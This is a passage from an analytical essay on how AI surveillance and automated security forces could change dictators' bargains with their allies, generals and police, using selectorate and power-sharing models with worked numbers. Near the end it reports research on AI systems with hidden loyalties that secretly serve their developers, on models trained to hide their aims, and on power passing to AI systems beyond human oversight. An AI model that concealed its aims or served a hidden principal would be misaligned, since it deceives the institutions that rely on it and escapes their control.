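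The software of the 2000s and 2010s is a closer precedent for AI, but it mostly replaced people who had no power to depose a ruler, and nobody in that period replaced an army with machines. A web filter could also be used against a ruler, because it works for whoever has the password, whereas a mamluk might refuse to join a plot for fear of losing his place if it succeeded. The loyalty norm only gives a ruler a hold over the people who run the filter.

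## What changes when AI watches the ruler's allies?

A ruler can also turn surveillance software on the people who could depose him. The street cameras and message-reading software used on citizens can also track a general's car and read a minister's messages. Since insiders removed most of the dictators in Svolik's data, a ruler may gain more from using AI to watch his colleagues than to watch the public.

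### What informers and meetings reveal

Informers tell a ruler which of his allies are disloyal but tell the allies nothing about him, whereas meetings of a politburo or ruling council inform both sides. Boix and Svolik point out that most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one party. They argue that regular meetings, with accepted rules about who attends and how members decide, narrow the gap between what the ruler and his allies know. His allies notice if he stops calling the meetings or leaves someone out.

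Suppose a regime has nothing to share in one year out of four, and the ruler secretly keeps everything in one out of ten of the other years. When an ally receives nothing, there is only a 23 percent chance that he cheated her, so if she rebelled, she would be attacking an honest ruler about three times out of four. A council that checks the accounts every year can tell her whether he cheated. This also protects the ruler, because his allies won't rebel when there was nothing to share.

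If only the ruler controls AI surveillance, he can find out whom the finance minister telephones, but the minister can't use it to find out where the oil money went. The ruler may also see less point in holding meetings with his allies. In Boix and Svolik's model, rulers abandon power-sharing bodies once the balance of power has shifted markedly in their favour, and a ruler who can see a rebellion coming has less need to reassure his allies.

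More information about a ruler does not always restrain him, however. *Selectorate's information and dictator's accountability* (Gilli and Li, 2019) describes a model in which some dictators want the same policies as the public and others profit from bad ones. The allies know which kind they have. If they are likely to keep their positions after a coup, they remove a dictator who profits from bad policies even if he governs well, so he may as well take what he can first. If a coup is riskier for them and citizens might revolt, they remove him only when he governs badly, which gives him a reason to govern well. A council that checks the accounts is more useful to allies than a good judgement of the ruler's character, because it lets them base their loyalty on what he does.

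Surveillance also can't make the ruler's promises believable, as a party does in Magaloni's account. Watching an official more closely doesn't convince him that he has a future in the regime. It may make him doubt that future if the ruler starts using surveillance reports to overrule the party.

### Why watched allies put up with more

In *When Algorithms Replace Parties*, Martínez Pérez (2026) argues that allies who know they are being watched hide their real opinions and talk less to one another, which makes it harder for them to coordinate and bargain with the ruler as a group.

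Suppose, as before, that allies who rebel get 60 if they win and the equivalent of −40 if they lose. A plotter needs eight commanders and has to approach each separately. The rebellion succeeds 80 percent of the time if all eight approaches stay secret, and it fails if the ruler detects any of them.

| Chance that the ruler detects any one approach | Chance that all eight stay secret | Chance that the rebellion succeeds | What rebelling is worth |
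|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 68% | 28 |
| 5% | 66% | 53% | 13 |
| 10% | 43% | 34% | −6 |

The last column also shows the least the ruler can leave his allies without provoking a revolt. He has to leave them 28 if he detects one approach in fifty, but he can leave them nothing if he detects one in ten. Surveillance can miss nine approaches out of ten and still make rebellion not worth the risk. Many potential plotters would never make the first approach, so they would never learn that others were willing.

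Boix and Svolik would put less weight on conversation, because they argue that rebellions depend more on facts such as the balance of power than on whether the allies share the same expectations. In their model, each ally decides whether to join a rebellion based on her own private estimate of what it is worth, so silencing the allies changes little unless it also stops a challenger's offer from reaching them.

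Surveillance could still help the ruler in this model by making punishment more certain. In the earlier example, the ruler had cut an ally's pay to 10, and she would join a rebellion only if offered more than 55, because she faced a penalty of 100 if it failed. If the ruler can identify only three-quarters of those who took part, the expected penalty falls to 75, and she joins for any offer above 42.5. Phone records that identify everyone would raise the threshold back to 55, so she would refuse an offer of 50.

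Allies who already put up with small breaches of their bargain with the ruler will put up with larger ones when the ruler is watching them. Surveillance also discourages the private conversations in which they might discover that the ruler has cheated several of them at once. Because more power grabs would go unpunished, contested autocracies could become established ones sooner.

### Selectorate theory's reading

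In selectorate theory, watching the members of the winning coalition does not change how many of them the ruler needs. But surveillance does make a challenger's offer less attractive, because the ruler may catch a defector before the challenger can reward her. If he catches her with probability c and she then gets nothing, the coalition's share of revenue in the simplified formula becomes:

(1 − c)(1 − d)/(1 − (1 − c)dW/S)

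The ruler in the earlier example paid his ten supporters about $110 a year out of a revenue of $1,000. He pays about $52 if he catches half of all defectors, and about $10 if he catches nine in ten.

Surveillance can bring the ruler's bill below $100 because it makes the one large payment that a challenger offers unlikely to arrive. Shrinking the coalition could not do this, because the ruler would still have had to match that payment. Surveillance also suits the surprise purges that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe, because it can show the ruler who is least attached to him without alerting those people.

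Selectorate theory thus predicts that supporters will get less, whereas Martínez Pérez expects the ruler to keep fewer of them. Boix and Svolik's model gives a clearer reason for his prediction. In it, the ruler recruits allies to make up the difference between his power and the power needed to govern. If governing takes 50 percent of the country's power and he has 20 percent, he needs allies who hold another 30. If surveillance raises his share to 30 percent, he needs allies who hold only 20 and can drop the rest.

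### Evidence from 65 autocracies

Martínez Pérez, a doctoral candidate at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, tested his argument in papers for conferences of the European Consortium for Political Research. His sample covers 65 autocracies in what he calls the Global South and East from 2000 to 2023. He measured the spread of AI surveillance with an index that the political scientist Steve Feldstein compiled from government and NGO reports, technology companies' records and international media. He took indicators of elite cohesion, party organization and personalism from V-Party, a dataset of expert ratings of political parties.

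*Targeting Loyalty*, a companion paper by Martínez Pérez, uses the same index to study welfare. Martínez Pérez argues that rulers who don't know what citizens think have to buy support with expensive programmes for everyone, but that once they learn more through surveillance, they can reward some people and leave out others.

| Outcome | Change associated with AI surveillance |
|---|---|
| Size of the ruling coalition | Smaller |
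| Cohesion of the ruling party's elite | Higher |
| Personalism | Higher |
| Ruling party's local organization | Stronger |
| Opposition parties' share of seats | Lower |
| Universal welfare | Less |
| Clientelism (benefits in exchange for political support) | More |
| Political exclusion from public goods | More |

The welfare results count against the idea that a ruler who can identify protest organisers will be more generous to everyone else. The stronger local branches suggest that AI has not replaced parties altogether. Martínez Pérez argues that the ruler turns them into tools for controlling territory. He also expected surveillance to affect cohesion less in older parties, but does not say whether it did.

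Only the abstracts of these papers are public, and the conference organisers distribute the full papers through an app for participants. The abstracts give the direction of each result but not its size, and neither public version of the paper on parties explains how Martínez Pérez measured the ruling coalition. The measure matters because some estimates of coalition size also reflect party competition. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, for example, give a country points for competitive parties when they estimate W. On that scale, a weaker opposition could make the coalition look smaller even if the ruler had dropped no allies. A count of ministers, or of the groups they represent, would be better evidence.

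A higher cohesion score is also ambiguous, because experts can rate only the disagreements they know about, and Martínez Pérez argues that watched politicians hide theirs. A party whose members are afraid to disagree openly could therefore get the same score as one whose members agree.

His regressions include regime and year fixed effects, so in effect they compare each regime with itself over time and remove changes that affected every regime in the same year. This rules out explanations that stay constant, such as a country's colonial history, but not other changes in a regime around the time it bought the technology. A ruler who has just survived a coup attempt has a good reason to buy surveillance, and Timoneda and Chin found that such rulers often gain personal power quickly. The estimated effect of the cameras could then be the effect of the failed coup. A ruler may also buy cameras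 after he has sidelined the colleagues who would have objected.

The abstract for the April 2026 conference describes the results as associations. By September, Martínez Pérez was writing that adoption "reduces elite bargaining power and coalition size". The design he describes does not justify that causal claim.

His measure of surveillance is also a problem because it covers systems aimed mainly at the public, such as facial recognition, "safe city" projects, predictive policing and social media monitoring. According to Global Voices, researchers found that cameras in several African cities were clustered in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organise, where people have protested or where the press has annoyed the government. Cameras in those places are poorly suited to watching a defence minister. If coalitions did shrink, this may be because rulers who felt safer from the public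 needed fewer allies to help control it, even if they knew no more than before about what those allies were saying.

### Why surveillance makes mistakes

Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that AI can find a regime's enemies reliably. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a cut-off. Lowering it catches more opponents but also flags more innocent people, who may then turn against the regime, while raising it lets more real threats go undetected. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that better technology can't remove it.

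Their main reason is that active opponents are rare. Suppose a system is 99 percent accurate and one citizen in 10,000 is a threat. In a city of a million people, it would flag 99 of the 100 real threats and 9,999 innocent people. Checking every alert by hand would sacrifice the speed that made AI attractive. Citizens also adapt, by inventing slang or leaving their phones at home, so the system learns from behaviour that has already changed. And officials and vendors distort the data to make themselves look good.

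Anastasopoulos and Lian's chief example is the health code that Chinese authorities used during the pandemic, a green, yellow or red status that could decide whether someone was allowed to travel. Local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red in 2022 to keep them from travelling to a protest. After demonstrations across the country that November, the government abruptly lifted many of its controls. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings "threshold whiplash". But the government was also under economic strain, so the episode is better evidence of public anger at rigid digital rules than of a failure of prediction.

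Repression can also spoil the data that AI learns from. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested this with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a real Chinese company's model for scoring how politically sensitive a post is. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, he reports that censorship AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. People who censor themselves leave few examples of what they would otherwise say, so a model trained on their posts is badly prepared for when they speak openly. Adding more censored data barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users could speak more freely, improved accuracy significantly. Yang had results by July 2023, when Farrell (2023) described the experiment in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*.

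That last result makes the problem look less serious now than in 2023. Censors increasingly use large language models, which learn from text from around the world, so they may already have some of the benefit that Yang got from Twitter. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) still sees a limit to this benefit, because political discussion inside China often differs sharply in language and style from discussion on Western platforms.

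Spoiled data also matters less for some tools, such as facial recognition, because people can hide their opinions more easily than their faces. ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control* describes research by the economist Martin Beraja and his colleagues, who found that police and other local government units bought more facial-recognition AI where there had been more unrest, and that its use suppressed dissent.

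### Do the same limits protect insiders?

Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument about rarity is much weaker when applied to the few hundred people who could remove a ruler. In the table, 15 of the 300 insiders, or 5 percent, are plotting.

| People watched | Real threats | Accuracy | Threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 citizens | 100 | 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
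| 300 insiders | 15 | 99% | 15 | 3 | 84% |
| 300 insiders | 15 | 80% | 12 | 57 | 17% |

Investigators could easily look into the 18 insiders in the second row. But AI is unlikely to recognise plots with 99 percent accuracy, because coups are rare and it would have few examples to learn from. With 80 percent accuracy, it would flag 57 innocent allies.

Surveillance mistakes about allies would be more dangerous than mistakes about ordinary citizens. A general who hears that he is on a list still commands his troops. The mamluks killed Turanshah because they expected to lose their positions. Errors also make loyal allies feel insecure, and a ruler has to pay insecure supporters more. He could therefore lose more from the insecurity that surveillance causes than he saves by making defection harder.

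The ruler does not have to act on every alert, though. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying known people in controlled settings and at sorting leads for human investigators. A ruler already knows who his generals are but needs help following what they do. Even a crude system could tell him that two commanders who never used to meet have met three times this month.

Secret police could watch a ruler's allies long before AI. East Germany found enough spies to watch a whole population, so a dictatorship could surely find enough to follow 300 officials. The harder problem was trusting the spies, who might warn a friend or join a plot. If AI does most of the listening, fewer people know what the ruler knows, and this may help the ruler more than the extra coverage does.

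The data problem, by contrast, is probably worse among insiders. They have more to lose than ordinary citizens by speaking freely, and no uncensored foreign website records what ministers think of their leader. Farrell notes that a ruler's domestic enemies are often frustrated minorities within the ruling class. If Martínez Pérez is right that watched allies hide their opinions, surveillance makes those minorities harder to find.

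But a ruler may not need to find the resentful generals. If none of them dares to approach another, their resentment cannot turn into a coup. Fear of being watched can deter them even when the technology works badly. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They expect the bluff to fail among citizens once people see the system make mistakes. Insiders might see through it sooner, since some of them bought the system and know its faults. Their silence also hurts the ruler when he needs honest advice or has to decide which commander to trust in a crisis.

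The Henan health codes point to another risk, because the officials who ran the system apparently used it for their own purposes. A security chief could likewise use AI monitoring to make a rival look disloyal, and a ruler who saw only the chief's reports might never know. The ruler could let another agency check the raw data, but then more insiders could see which of their colleagues were unhappy, and someone planning a coup needs that information.

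## What changes when AI does the work of soldiers and police?

A ruler who can read his generals' messages still needs their troops. He therefore faces what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. An army strong enough to protect him from a rebellion is also strong enough to depose him, but a weaker one may lose to the rebels.

In most older theories, rulers keep their armies weak to avoid coups, and accept the risk of building a competent force only when they expect a serious threat from outside the regime. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, found a flaw in this reasoning: officers who overthrow a government also inherit its enemies. If a coup has a 60 percent chance of success and the new junta would then have an even chance of beating those enemies, the plotters have only a 30 percent chance of taking power and keeping it. A stronger enemy makes a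 coup less attractive, so a ruler who faces a serious threat may be able to trust a competent army.

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that soldiers can also be disloyal without staging a coup, by declining to stop an uprising or a rebellion. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason. Such armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have little motive to save the ruler, even if none of them wants his job. In his account, a competent army is loyal only when the rebels are radical enough to threaten everyone in the regime.

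### How the Romanian army changed sides

Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania should have been fairly safe, judging only by the risk of a coup. In *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships*, a chapter of his 2012 book, Svolik notes that the communist dictatorships of Eastern Europe kept firm political control of their armies for most of their existence. In Latin America, by contrast, soldiers helped remove or install about two of every three leaders between 1946 and 2008.

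Ceauşescu also avoided depending on the army. He relied on the Securitate, his secret police, and divided responsibility for national defence between the regular forces and the Patriotic Guards, who answered to the Communist Party. Bacon describes twenty years of neglect that alienated the regular forces.

Romania's army at first fired on the protesters of December 1989. Its units in Timişoara, where the uprising began, changed sides on 20 December. In Bucharest, regular soldiers joined Interior Ministry troops in a night of bloody repression, and the army went over to the protesters only on the morning of 22 December, according to *Romania*, a study of the revolution and its aftermath. The army then fought gunmen who were apparently still loyal to Ceauşescu. Ursu and Bădilă (2025) describe a brief counter-revolution, bloodier than the revolution itself, and attribute it largely to Ceauşescu's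 tyrannical leadership and his Securitate.

Romania had plotters too. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* describes a group of middle-ranking officials who had been conspiring for some time with retired generals and Securitate officers, and who acted when a spontaneous uprising gave them the chance. Much about those days is still unclear, and in this case it is hard to distinguish a coup from a refusal to fight. But retired generals command no troops, so the conspirators needed the serving army to stop defending Ceauşescu.

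### Why watching the generals is not enough

Suppose an uprising has begun, and the officers can fire on the crowd, stand aside or stage a coup. If they fire, they have an 80 percent chance of saving the regime and receiving what the ruler has promised them; otherwise they get nothing. A moderate opposition would let the army keep most of its budget, so standing aside is worth 45 to them. A coup, allowing for the risk of failure, is worth 30. The officers fire only if 80 percent of their promised pay is worth more than 45, so the ruler has to offer them more than 56.

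| Opposition | Is a coup possible? | Value of standing aside | Value of a coup | Pay needed for the army to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Yes | 45 | 30 | 56 |
| Moderate | No | 45 | 0 | 56 |
| Radical | Yes | 5 | 30 | 38 |
| Radical | No | 5 | 0 | 6 |

If the opposition is moderate, a ruler who uses surveillance to rule out a coup saves nothing, because his officers can still stand aside. Surveillance can catch a plotter because he has to approach other commanders, but an officer can decide on the day of a protest to keep his men in their barracks. The ruler in the second row is therefore safe from coups, which brought down most of the leaders in Svolik's data, but he still depends on the army when a crowd gathers.

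Rulers have long tied officers' fate to their own so that officers gain less by standing aside. Syria's Asad family, who were Alawis, favoured other members of this Shia minority for key security posts. Alawi officers could expect to suffer if the regime fell, so they had good reason to fight for it. This worked for years, but much of the Syrian army gave up with little resistance when rebels overran the country in late 2024.

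### What soldiers charge

Police and internal security agencies carry out most everyday repression. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012) explains that these forces lack the personnel, equipment and training to put down an uprising of tens of thousands of people. Any dictator must therefore rely on soldiers as a last resort, which is why soldiers can demand so much in return. Svolik quotes David Hume, who wrote in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his mamluks "like men, by their opinion".

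Soldiers can demand more when the ruler needs them more. Tunisia's presidents, Habib Bourguiba and then Ben Ali, relied on internal security forces and kept the army out of politics. When soldiers tried to take part in the ruling party's congress in 1979, Bourguiba refused to attend and dismissed his defence minister. The army had few privileges to defend when protests overwhelmed the police in the winter of 2010–11. Its chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, defied Ben Ali's order to help, and Ben Ali fled the country.

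Cuba's governments in the 1930s needed their army so much that it could dictate to them. Gerardo Machado had used the army to repress people he might have compromised with, and after his fall in 1933 his successors relied on it to keep order. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that expanded the army's role in rural education. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and Congress complied because it expected a coup if it refused.

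When a ruler needs his soldiers but could survive a quarrel with them, neither side knows how far the other will go. Soldiers threaten to intervene, governments test whether they mean it, and sometimes one side miscalculates. Svolik calls this brinkmanship bargaining. Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's elected prime minister, was popular when he forced out one army chief in 1998. By 1999 his popularity had faded, and he lost office in a coup when he tried to dismiss the next chief, Pervez Musharraf. In *Contracting on Violence*, Svolik (2013) tested this account of bargaining with data on many countries and found support for his prediction that soldiers are most likely to intervene when the threat from the masses is neither very small nor very large.

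### A force that obeys one person

Forethought describes AI that is loyal to one person. If such AI could fight, it would free a ruler from this bargaining. A head of state might get such a force by insisting on it in a crisis, or because its designers never settled what the machines should do when his orders conflict with the law. Once he had used it to seize power, he could replace even his closest allies. He might not need machines throughout the army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

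Officers may stand aside if a new government offers them a budget or an amnesty, but such offers would have no effect on machines. Ceauşescu and Ben Ali both fell after soldiers stopped defending them, and a crowd facing obedient machines could not hope for that. Forethought's researchers regard people's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders as one of the main checks on power throughout history. They want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. This would give the machines something like a soldier's ability to refuse, though a dictator would presumably prefer to buy systems without that training.

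Replacing soldiers with obedient machines would not by itself end the threat of a coup, because the people who command the machines may still want power. Plotters in a human army have to win over other officers, and Spain's 1981 coup failed partly because the King reached senior commanders by telephone. Machines built to obey could not be persuaded in this way. If only the ruler could command them, he would have little to fear from them, but if three other people could too, each could stage a coup without recruiting anyone.

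To keep his forces loyal, a ruler would only have to pay for the machines, their power and repairs, and the people who look after them. Generals would lose the leverage that won them business empires and vetoes over policy. But Svolik's findings suggest that a ruler might be in more danger during the transition. Suppose he depends on his army and then automates half of it. His generals may no longer be able to dictate to him, but they could still overthrow him, and both sides would have to guess how far the other would go. The generals would also know that the rest of the army was going to be automated, so, like the mamluks who killed Turanshah, they would have a reason to act while they still could.

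Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states, economies and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to take part in them. Even the worst governments of the past relied on people, so those people had some influence, and a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. If governments and firms replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better, that limit could disappear without anyone intending it or plotting to seize power. One example of the influence people would lose is soldiers' ability to refuse to fire on a crowd.

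Both arguments combine a well-supported historical claim, that dictators have needed soldiers and have fallen without them, with a forecast about machines that nobody has built. Researchers also disagree about how much armies matter compared with everything else AI might change. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of explanations for the rise and survival of democracy, concludes that the automation of labour and rising inequality threaten democracies most. It treats military automation as a contributing factor that helps autocrats.

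### The work that still needs people

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats with unprecedented powers of surveillance still rely on henchmen to carry out coercion, and that these henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. He expects AI to raise autocrats' costs in unexpected ways.

This could happen, for example, if better surveillance creates more work for the police. In the earlier example of a city of a million people, a system that was 99 percent accurate flagged about 10,100 people, nearly all of them innocent. If an officer needs a day to question each one, 500 officers will need about 20 working days to get through the list. An officer who is tired of the job, or who knows the family, can report that nobody was at home. And if the ruler hires more police, he depends on more people who could let him down.

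Police can also use their position to enrich themselves. *Preventive Repression*, by Dragu and Przeworski, models security agents who can cheat a ruler in two ways. They can use their political influence to take a larger share of what he gains from power, or they can turn to corruption, which leaves him less protected. An officer with a list of suspects can do both, by selling people their removal from it and using what he learns about the powerful to bargain with the ruler.

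Lian's argument fits 2026 better than Forethought's. Armed drones have changed how armies fight, but people still supply, repair and direct them, and no police force relies on robots to search flats, make arrests and guard prisoners. Iran had AI-driven cameras in its streets in January 2026 and still needed gunmen to put down the protests. Forethought's researchers themselves noted in April 2025 that military AI systems only followed instructions, while human operators were responsible for obeying the law.

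The disagreement is about what happens as the technology improves, and Lian's point may weaken well before machines can do everything. A ruler who needs 50,000 men to control the streets has to recruit from the whole country, including people who sympathise with the protesters. If drones and software cut the number to 2,000, he may be able to recruit them all from people who would fall with him. Saddam Hussein's internal security services recruited overwhelmingly from Tikrit, his home region. Such men can still refuse an order, but they have much less reason to.

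### Who guards the machines?

A ruler who replaced his soldiers with machines would still depend on the people who control and maintain them. Unless he planned every patrol himself, he would have to let commanders give orders, and each of them could misuse that power. He could require several officials to approve any large operation, as Forethought recommends for democracies. But those officials could then refuse to approve force against a mass protest, as his soldiers could have.

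The ruler would also depend on engineers, whose disloyalty would be harder to notice than a general's. Forethought warns of AI systems that seem to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that developed them. Systems with such a loyalty could build it into later generations, so the betrayal might have begun years before the army bought any of them. In 2025 researchers could already train models to hide their aims, but Forethought described this deception as basic and easy to discover. It expects such deception to become harder to find, especially if the company has much better AI than the people inspecting its products.

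The ruler could ask other experts to check the system, but he couldn't check them unless he understood the technology himself. Niu (2026) calls this kind of problem a verification gap and compares it to the history of imperial China. Niu describes "chancellorization", in which a ruler keeps his formal authority while real power moves to those who manage the administration for him. AI can speed this up by making failures harder to see but no less likely. A dictator might keep receiving reassuring reports about a force that no longer worked or was no longer under his control.

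Dictators would also depend on the companies that supply chips, models, spare parts and updates. Few countries can make advanced chips or train the best models, so most dictators would have to buy them abroad. Feldstein (2019) described China as driving the spread of AI technology to authoritarian and illiberal governments. A foreign supplier is unlikely to try to take power itself, which makes it safer than a general in one respect. But its government may want a port, a vote at the United Nations or a different successor to the dictator, and could threaten to withhold repairs during a crisis. Bahrain's monarchy faced a similar trade-off in 2011, when 1,200 troops from Saudi Arabia helped it survive an uprising. The foreign soldiers had little reason to side with the protesters, but relying on them made the monarchy dependent on a neighbour.

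Buying AI systems from several suppliers would make it harder for any one of them to betray the ruler. Forethought recommends this to democracies because it reduces the risk of hidden loyalties and of a single flaw that would let hackers into most of an army's machines at once. Dictators have taken similar precautions before, as when Ceauşescu divided his country's defence between rival forces. But each supplier would bring its own engineers, and the ruler would need someone to make the systems work together, who might become more important than any of the suppliers.

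All this assumes the machines do what somebody tells them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may come to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee closely, so that power passes to the systems themselves. Forethought also raises the possibility that a group could stage a coup with AI whose aims it had misunderstood, and then lose power to it. A ruler in that position would face the guardianship dilemma in its original form, with guards whose motives he understood even less than those of his generals.

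### A few supporters nobody can replace

Automation could therefore leave a ruler with far fewer supporters, including some he cannot do without. In selectorate theory, paying them may cost him more than paying the army did. The table uses the simplified formula from earlier, with a yearly revenue of $1,000 and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Size of the winning coalition | Size of the selectorate | Total cost to the ruler | Pay per member |
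|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | $110 | $11 |
| 3 | 300 | $101 | $34 |
| 3 | 6 | $182 | $61 |

The first row could describe ten generals drawn from a hundred senior officers. If three engineers replace them and another 297 people could do the job, the ruler saves about $9. If only three others could do it, he pays $72 more than he paid the generals. A ruler would have a strong reason to train more engineers than he needs. Sultans had a similar way to expand their supply of soldiers, since they could always buy more slaves to serve.

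The formula may still understate the engineers' power, because selectorate theory assumes that a supporter can threaten the ruler only by joining a challenger. An engineer who can shut down the ruler's army can threaten him without a challenger.

In power-sharing models, replacing soldiers and police with AI would change who can enforce a bargain with the dictator. A dictator who gives his engineers the controls and pays them well has shared power in Meng and colleagues' strict sense, even if he didn't mean to. His promises to the engineers are more believable than his promises to the generals he dismissed, because he can't safely cheat the engineers. But they could also use the controls to attack him, as the Chadian defence minister used his own troops against the government. A foreign supplier that only wants to keep its contract would be a safer partner, because it has little to gain from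 replacing a paying customer.

Scholars of regime types would ask who controls the AI soldiers and police, and what role those people could return to after leaving power. A dictator who commanded the machines himself would score higher on the index of personalism. If a military junta controlled them jointly, its officers could still restrain their leader. The officers might also find it harder to leave power peacefully, because they would have fewer troops to go back to commanding.

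Unlike officers and party officials, many engineers could find work in another country. They would have less reason than a mamluk or a dictator's relative to defend the ruler to the end, and could leave when his position looked weak. He could stop them by confiscating their passports or threatening their families, but that would give them a reason to want him gone while they were still running his army.

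## What does each framework forecast for the same regime?

The frameworks are easier to compare when applied to the same invented dictatorship. Its ruler has a yearly revenue of $1,000 and depends on 100 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000 people. Supporters value a dollar next year as much as 90 cents today. AI then takes over the work of 90 supporters, and the ruler keeps the other ten.

### What the ruler pays

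The simplified selectorate formula shows how much the ruler must pay before and after the change. The result depends on how many people could fill the ten remaining places.

| Coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | Total payments | Pay per member | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | $110 | $1.10 | $890 |
| 10 | 1,000 | $101 | $10.10 | $899 |
| 10 | 100 | $110 | $11.00 | $890 |
| 10 | 20 | $182 | $18.20 | $818 |

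If 1,000 people could still fill the ten remaining places, dropping 90 supporters saves the ruler $9, less than 1 percent of his revenue. The 90 used to receive $99 in total, and $90 of that now goes to the ten who remain, raising their pay ninefold.

This small saving disappears if AI makes the remaining jobs harder to fill. With fewer than 100 qualified people, the ruler pays more than he did before AI, and with only 20 his bill rises by two-thirds. If he only wanted to save money, he would do better to keep all 100 supporters and watch them, since catching half of all defectors would cut the bill to about $52.

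The formula covers only private goods, but a smaller coalition also changes what the ruler spends money on. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' $1,000 example, supporters prefer cash to a public good if there are fewer than 50 of them. This ruler goes from 100 supporters, who would prefer the public good, to ten, who would prefer the cash. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita 2023) finds that public goods and freedoms also decline the longer a leader stays in power, although coalition size matters more. If AI also kept the ruler in office longer, the public would lose from both the smaller coalition and the longer tenure.

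These figures hold revenue at $1,000, although AI could change that too. *AI-tocracy dynamics* (Gomes, 2026) simulates an economy whose government invests in digital surveillance. Even a deeply autocratic regime can have fast AI progress if the surveillance works well, but if it works badly, deeper autocracy goes with declining AI technology, output and welfare. A 20 percent fall in revenue would cost the invented ruler about $180 a year, twenty times what he saved by dropping 90 people.

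### What the ten can do to him

Power-sharing theorists would ask whether the ten could remove the ruler. The earlier rebellion example fits this regime if every amount is multiplied by ten. The ruler promised his allies $500 and wants to give them only $100. Rebels who win get $600, and rebels who lose suffer a punishment as bad as losing $400. The allies accept the cut unless their chance of success is greater than one half.

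| Situation | Allies | Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Least the ruler can leave them | Selectorate formula (S = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | $200 | $110 |
| AI watches the remaining allies | 10 | 40% | $0 | $101 |
| The remaining allies control armed machines | 10 | 70% | $300 | $101 |

Before AI, the cut to $100 would start a revolt. If surveillance lowers the allies' chance of winning one to 40 percent, the ruler can take the whole share of the ten who remain. If those ten instead control the armed machines, he has to leave them more than he left all 100 before.

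A selectorate theorist could reply that few people know how to run armed machines. If only 20 do, the formula gives $182, which is at least a change in the same direction. But the ten get this money because they are hard to replace, not because they are dangerous. An expert in tax software might be just as hard to replace but could never stage a coup. In power-sharing models, the drone commander would get more than the tax expert.

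Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suspect that if losing a few supporters were enough to bring a ruler down, even without a rival coalition to replace his, he would recruit more than he needs, so that a plotter would have to win over several of them. Extra supporters would help a ruler who needs ministers to approve his decrees, but not one whose ten allies can each turn the machines on him, because an eleventh could do so too.

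The percentages in the table are assumptions, and nobody in a real regime would know them. In *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*, Félix, Duarte and colleagues criticise the literature on autocracies for relying on equilibrium models, in which everyone already responds as well as possible to everyone else. They argue that such models leave out how little the dictator, his supporters and his opponents know. If the invented ruler believed that surveillance had cut his allies' chance to 40 percent when it was still 60, he would take everything and provoke a revolt. He could easily make this mistake, given the errors that Anastasopoulos and Lian expect from predictive surveillance.

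### Getting rid of ninety people

The ruler also has to survive the change from 100 supporters to ten. *Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2017) extends the basic selectorate model to cover this kind of danger, adding coups, revolutions, economic crises and the leader's illness. In this model, a threatened leader can respond with a purge, democratization, or more public or private goods.

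Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) test this extended theory in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*. They expect a leader to shrink the coalition when a coup is the greater danger and to enlarge it when a mass uprising is. When both risks are high, the leader has to guess which is greater, so institutions become volatile. They estimated each leader's risks from factors such as health, experience and the economy. These estimates predicted institutional change at least as well as actual coups and revolts did, probably because leaders often act early enough to prevent the event they fear.

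Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, expects the opposite timing, arguing that rulers purge when their allies' ability to stage a coup is temporarily low. A ruler who already faces a high risk of a coup may cause one by starting a purge. In Guinea-Bissau in 1998, President Vieira dismissed his military chief of staff, Ansumane Mané, and Mané and his supporters promptly rebelled.

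In Sudduth's model, a ruler's allies compare their chance of rebelling successfully now with their chance later. Suppose the chance is 30 percent this year because the ruler has just installed a surveillance system, but the allies expect it to recover to 60 percent once they learn to evade the system. The ruler can remove enough of them to keep next year's chance at 30 percent. Since waiting would not lower their chance, they do not rebel.

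In the same model, allies can rebel early if AI is going to weaken them permanently. Suppose a coup has a 60 percent chance of success now, and the allies expect that to fall to 40 percent next year whatever the ruler does. They then rebel at once, before anyone has lost a job. The ruler can't calm them with a promise, because next year he will offer them only what a coup would be worth then. The model may exaggerate the danger, since it assumes that plotters who fail simply end up with nothing, and a harsher punishment would make them more cautious. But it implies that announcing an automation programme years in advance is dangerous.

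For the invented regime, the extended selectorate theory therefore suggests that the ruler dismisses the 90 while their chance is still 60 percent, because he fears them most then. Sudduth's argument suggests that he waits until surveillance has weakened them and acts before they adapt.

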